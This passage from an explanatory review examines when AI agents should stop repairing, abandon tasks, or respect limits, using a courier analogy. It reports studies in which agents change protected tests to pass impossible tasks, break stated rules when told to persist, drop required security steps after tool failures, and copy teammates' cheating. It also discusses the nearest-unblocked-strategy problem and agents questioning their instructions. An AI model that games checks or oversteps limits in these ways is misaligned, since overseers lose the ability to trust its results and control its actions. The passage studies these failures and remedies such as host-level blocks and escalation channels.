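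Neither finding shows that an agent judged a goal hopeless while it was still reachable. ToolMaze lists every working route through each task, so it could be used to test this directly. Researchers could compare how often an agent aborts while a route is still open with how often it continues when none is left.

The two faults need different remedies, so changing the retry limit cannot fix both. A higher limit gives an agent more time in a loop, and a lower one stops some agents that would have recovered. Agents also take detours after a failure, some of them unauthorised, which raises the separate question of what they are allowed to try.

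### When to stop repairing

Many agents check their work, repair it if the check fails, and check again. If the checker is always right, the agent can stop when the work passes. But a checker that is a language model may reject good work, and the repair may then spoil it.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a stopping rule for this situation. Let b be the probability that the current plan is valid, α the chance that a repair mends an invalid plan, and β the chance that a repair spoils a valid one. The expected gain from one more repair is:

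(1 − b)α − bβ

This is positive only if b is below a threshold:

b* = α / (α + β)

Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.75. If 90 per cent of an agent's plans are valid at first and it repairs every plan in each round, regardless of the check results, the share of valid plans falls to 84 per cent after one round and 76 per cent after five. If only 50 per cent are valid at first, the share rises instead. In both cases, it approaches 75 per cent as the rounds continue.

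The checker's errors affect how much the agent can learn about b, but they do not change the threshold. Suppose the checker passes 30 per cent of invalid plans and rejects 20 per cent of valid ones. The agent initially thinks its plan has a 0.6 chance of being valid and runs the check three times.

| Checks passed | Chance that the plan is valid | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | Repair |
| 1 | 0.25 | Repair |
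| 2 | 0.753 | Stop |
| 3 | 0.97 | Stop |

With two passes, the decision is very close. If β were 0.09 instead of 0.1, the threshold would be 0.77 and the agent should repair. A single mistake this close to the threshold does little harm, but an agent that repeats it every round can do lasting damage.

Wu and colleagues estimate α and β from up to 300 labelled examples of plans before and after repair, and the checker's error rates from repeated checks without labels. These estimates need only be accurate enough for the agent to tell whether another repair would help or harm. If the checker is little better than chance, the agent can't tell, so they propose a fallback that keeps the current plan unless a new one does better in the checks by a sufficient margin.

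On a deliberately difficult version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the rule produced a valid answer 60.6 percentage points more often than always making five repairs, and it made 0.72 repairs on average. Wu and colleagues measured values of β as high as 0.94, at which nearly every repair of a valid plan makes it invalid, so always making five repairs can be a very weak baseline. The gain does not measure how much better the rule is than making no repairs.

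The calculation also assumes that errors in repeated checks are independent. A language model that misreads a plan once may misread it the same way three times. In the example, three passes raise the chance that the plan is valid to 0.97 if the checks are independent, but only to 0.80 if they always agree. The searchers for Flight 447 faced the same problem, because the aircraft's two beacons might have failed together.

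The rule accounts for only the next repair. Looking one step ahead was enough for an agent deciding when to quit a search, because its confidence could only fall until it succeeded. Here, a new set of checks follows each repair and may show that another repair is worthwhile, so the rule can make the agent stop slightly too soon.

The rule also leaves out the option of giving up. Suppose repairs fix 5 per cent of invalid plans and spoil 15 per cent of valid ones. The threshold is then 0.25, so an agent whose plan has a 0.3 chance of being valid should stop repairing it and, under the rule, go ahead with it. If a valid plan is worth 15, an invalid one is worth nothing and handing the task back is worth 6, the agent should hand the task back, because going ahead is worth 4.5 on average.

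## When an obstacle is a limit the agent should respect

Whether the courier should look for another way over when the bridge is shut depends on why it is shut. If a fallen tree is blocking the road, squeezing past on the pavement is good planning. If the police have closed the bridge, the pavement is probably closed too. In both cases, a planner that scores plans only by whether they reach the goal deletes the blocked road from its map and takes the best remaining plan.

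### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose the police closed the bridge because an inspector found a crack in it. The dispatcher gives the courier's planner a new rule against using the bridge's roadway. The table shows how much charge the courier needs to reach the house from its current position.

| Way across | Charge | Crosses the cracked bridge? |
|---|---|---|
| Roadway | 2 | Yes |
| Pavement beside the roadway | 2.5 | Yes |
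| Cycle track on the other side | 3 | Yes |
| Ferry | 9 | No |

The courier first chose the roadway because it is a short crossing close to the house. The pavement is too, so the courier now takes that. If the dispatcher also forbids the pavement, the courier will take the cycle track. It will take the ferry, which is what the dispatcher wanted, only after a third rule forbids the cycle track.

When a rule forbids some plans, the planner chooses the highest-scoring plan that remains. The rule does not change how the planner scores plans, and plans that closely resemble a forbidden one often score nearly as well.

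Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, call this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. They expect it to recur under these conditions:

- The agent chooses actions for their consequences, or uses some other search in which a similar option can meet the same criterion as the blocked one.
- The domain is so rich that designers cannot be sure they have described every relevant neighbour of the forbidden option.
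- The agent lacks a complete account of what its designers value in that domain.

Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition, because a designer who wants to forbid the centre square can check the other eight. Chess is much richer, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't need to keep adding rules about which positions are good.

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame, is an early example. It found a powerful use for a rule about swapping damaged ships with ships in the rear, and the organisers changed the rule for 1982. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the fleet.

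Critics reply that nobody would write such narrow rules for a capable agent. They argue that a person told to keep off the roadway of a cracked bridge would understand that the pavement was also unsafe, and that an agent could learn the same from a few corrections. This works if the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the corrections. But if the dispatcher corrects the courier only when a camera records it on the bridge, the corrections fit "avoid the cameras" as well as "stay off the bridge".

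### Making limits part of the goal

Another reply is that a limit can be part of the goal. If the goal is only that the parcel is at the house, a courier that crossed the closed bridge has achieved it as fully as one that took the ferry. The designer can record in each state whether the courier has broken a limit, and count the delivery as a success only if it hasn't broken one. A courier that crosses the closed bridge can then no longer achieve the goal, so the planner avoids crossing it as it would avoid driving into the river.

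For this to work, the agent must treat breaking a limit as worse than giving up. Suppose the ferry has stopped, and the only other route is a track that has a 0.7 chance of being inside the closed area. If breaking a limit is no worse than any other failure, a courier that maximises its chance of success will try the track, because returning the parcel has no chance of success.

A fixed penalty for breaking a limit may also be too small. If a delivery is worth 15 and a returned parcel 6, the courier gains only 9 by crossing the bridge, so a penalty of 10 keeps it off. If a customer offers 40 for an urgent delivery, the penalty would have to be above 34. The same problem arises when an agent is made persistent by a very high penalty for failure. A courier that loses 500 by failing will break any limit with a penalty below 500.

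The limit also has to cover whatever makes the forbidden option bad, here the crack, and not just one example of it. A designer who cannot describe that feature could list the permitted routes instead. That is safer, but the courier would ignore a new footbridge until someone added it to the list.

Finally, the agent needs access to the limit whenever it replans. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that had to prepare a plan for reversing a failed software release but was not allowed to carry it out. Two runs of the same model took the same first two steps and diverged at the third, after the prohibition had dropped out of the model's context in one of them. These are case studies, so they show that this can happen but not how often. Designers who shorten an agent's history to remove old errors should therefore keep the limits in that history.

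### Questioning the goal after a failure

A stuck agent may also reconsider why it is doing the task. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) argue that doing so is useful but could destabilize the values that designers gave the agent.

Lucassen and colleagues describe an agent's plans as a stack. From top to bottom, a courier's might be to follow the dispatcher's instructions, deliver the parcel, cross the river and take the main road. To step back is to drop one or more of the lowest items and plan again from what is left. They propose that an agent should do this exactly when planning again from some item on the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. An agent that steps back sooner wastes time arriving at the same plan, and one that waits longer wastes time on a plan it is going to drop. Schut and Wooldridge's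 ideal agent follows a similar rule, deliberating only when doing so would change its intentions.

This criterion applies at every level. An agent that has learned to question the river crossing, and not only the road, may also question why it follows the dispatcher's instructions. Under the criterion, it should do so if reflection would lead it to abandon them. An agent whose good behaviour depends on not examining its values could therefore become less safe as it gets better at replanning.

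The argument depends on the agent's values being unstable in this way. If the courier would endorse its instructions after thinking about them, stepping back that far would change nothing. People may be a counterexample, since they may abandon a bad approach to a puzzle within seconds but stay in an unsuitable career for years. Defenders reply that people usually step back after a failure, and that careers seldom fail outright. An AI system doing difficult research would fail often, so it would have more occasions to question its larger goals.

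Lucassen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on older OpenAI models. In one test, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had to start solving quadratic equations by factoring and switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. The researchers interrupted the work at intervals and asked whether the model should change its approach. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes just before it switched, as the criterion predicts, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not. But different wordings of the question gave significantly different answers, and the researchers chose one arbitrarily. They also intended to use only equations that could not be factored, yet both printed examples can be factored.

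A second test used a bandit problem with three options. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but the ranking of GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o varied, and no model reliably settled on the best option. In a third test, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 chose between cards from the game Dominion. GPT-4 had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. When the researchers pointed out a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

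Lucassen and colleagues call these results very preliminary. Tidying up preferences between cards is very different from abandoning a commitment to follow instructions. No one seems to have published a repeat of the tests on newer models. Later experiments instead examined whether agents break rules when they are stuck, which an agent can do without any change in its values.

### Tasks with no legitimate solution

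In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written description of what the code should do. They told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was flawed, so a model could pass only by cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of repairs to large software projects when the researchers had changed one expected result, and on 54 per cent when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained problems with one changed result. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks, so difficulty alone does not explain the cheating.

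On a set of short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent with the loosest wording of the instructions and 1 per cent with the strictest.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of persistence. It gave 12 open models office tasks in fictional organisations, which an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need an approval that nobody was available to give. In half of the runs that had a rule, the instructions told the agent not to stop until the task was done, and an automatic message sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

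| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample of these runs, 89 per cent of the agents had written the rule down before acting. They most often gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding it.

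When instructed to be persistent, models broke rules stated in documents at rates ranging from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b, so persistence does not lead every model to break rules. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and they induced persistence through instructions, not training. They report that, according to OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026, agents trained to be persistent rarely abandoned tasks and increasingly used forbidden methods on those they could not solve.

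Some newer proprietary models have done better. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave seven impossible repair tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of them changed a protected test in 150 runs, except when a message falsely claimed that someone had authorised the change. With that message, they changed one in 3 of 52 runs. The runs came from only seven tasks, and the agents had explicit options to stop or ask a human, so the difference from the 2025 results may not be due to the models.

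*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that only 7 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated on impossible coding problems when working alone. 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case.

Vaid also found that seeing honest teammates fail could lead agents to cheat. None of the agents that had seen no earlier work cheated, compared with 14 per cent of those that had seen six teammates fail. A courier that sees six others turn back has good evidence that it will not get across either, but it still has no permission to use the closed bridge.

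Signs inside a model that it should give up on a task may also precede cheating. *Breaking Bad* (2026) measured an internal signal that a task was going badly and found that it rose before models cheated on impossible coding tasks. The signal also rose before cheating on a second set of tasks, though models cheated in only five of those runs. This timing does not by itself show that the signal causes cheating.

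### Security checks during recovery

Sometimes the obstacle is a fault, but the quickest way past it breaks a rule. Suppose the courier has to weigh each parcel before taking it onto the ferry, and the scales break. The courier may try the scales again or find another set, but it must not board with an unweighed parcel, even though the ferry is running.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested seven models on tasks that required a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it or backing it up before changing it. When the researchers made the protective tool fail, agents dropped the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5 per cent). When tools failed at random, they did so in 9 of 247 (3.6 per cent), partly because fewer of those runs had a fault. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so a score based only on completion would have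 counted them as successes.

Agents also worked without the required protection in 33.5 per cent of runs with no fault. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but it worked without protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with a failing protective tool.

Repeated failures made some models more likely to drop the protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped it in 7, 16 and 20 of 36 runs when the tool could fail once, twice and three times respectively. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, dropping it in 13, 10 and 11 runs.

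Ma and colleagues then had the host system, which the agent could not override, block any action that lacked its required protection. No agent lost a protection in the 576 runs with this block, compared with 97 losses in the runs without it. The block enforced the same conditions the researchers measured, so this mainly shows that it worked as designed. The completion rates are more informative. After a fault, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks when the host only blocked actions, and 21 of 33 when the host also gave it guidance on permitted ways to continue. For DeepSeek Flash, guidance raised completion from 28 of 36 tasks to 35 of 35.

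### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to limit the number of attempts. Across the models that Zhong and colleagues tested, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate on ordinary repairs from 80 to 83 per cent, and the average rate of cheating on impossible ones from 33 to 38 per cent. If one task in ten is impossible, the extra attempts would solve 27 more tasks in every 1,000 and add 5 cases of cheating. A limit of one attempt would then be worthwhile only if a case of cheating does more than about five times as much harm as a solved task does good.

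A limit also prevents some permitted successes. The courier gets in 78 per cent of the time with three attempts at the stiff latch, compared with 99 per cent with ten. A limit does not prevent early violations either. In half of the cases where Lee and colleagues' agents broke a rule only with persistence, they did so before the first automatic message.

Handing the task back has fewer drawbacks if the agent can tell when to do it. Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by asking for human help, which reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

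In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models solvable coding problems with faulty tests. Some runs included a tool for reporting the fault, and some included a written policy against cheating.

| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

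The agents solved 50.6 per cent of the problems with neither measure and 52.5 per cent with both, so they were not simply giving up. However, the uncertainty range includes a drop of about 5 percentage points. Gomez used only nine problems and excluded models that seldom cheated, so the first figure is not typical of all models. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more with either measure alone and improved only with both.

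Instructions also affect whether an agent that stops explains why. If it doesn't, someone else has to find out what went wrong. In Zhang's default runs, Claude Fable 5.1 always referred the problem to a human under the strict instructions but never did under the original benchmark's wording, although it still left the protected tests alone.

An agent that hands a task back too early leaves permitted options untried. To avoid this, *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) has the system check whether the agent's tools offer a permitted way to meet the missing requirement before accepting that the task is impossible. If there is none, the agent should finish every step that is still safe, refuse the one that conflicts with a limit and report the conflict. It must not change the task to make it possible. The courier could take the parcel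 as far as the ferry landing, but it could not count delivery to a different house as a success.

Each question to a human also takes time. If q is the probability that an obstacle is a real limit, h the harm of breaking it and a the cost of asking, the agent should ask before going round the obstacle when:

q × h > a

If the harm is 100 and the penalty for asking is 5, the courier should ask when q is above 0.05. It would ask at a police barrier but not in an ordinary traffic jam. An agent that accepted no risk of breaking a limit would also have to ask about every traffic jam.

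Labelling obstacles by type could make some of these questions unnecessary. *Kaer* (2026), which describes a system for replanning among several agents, distinguishes failures in which the agent has no permitted tool for the job, an input is incomplete, the requirements contradict each other, or the budget has run out. More time may help in the last case but not when the requirements conflict. *AgentAbstain* (2026) similarly recommends asking for missing information but refusing contradictory requests and explaining the contradiction.

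Accurate labels reduce useful persistence only slightly, but wrong ones can do a lot of harm. If a system labels a temporary fault as a refusal, the agent gives up a task it could have finished, and when a refusal is labelled as a fault, the agent tries to get around a limit it should respect.

Agents may also ignore accurate labels. In Vaid's experiments, a note saying that the test was faulty reduced copying of a teammate's cheat from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Ma and colleagues found that it made no consistent difference whether a protective step was reported as failed, incomplete or unknown, although they did not compare faults with refusals. In 68 runs, agents planned to go ahead even after receiving verified evidence that the protection was missing. A courier that behaved like this would need more than a notice that the scales were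 broken, and someone would have to stop unweighed parcels at the ferry.
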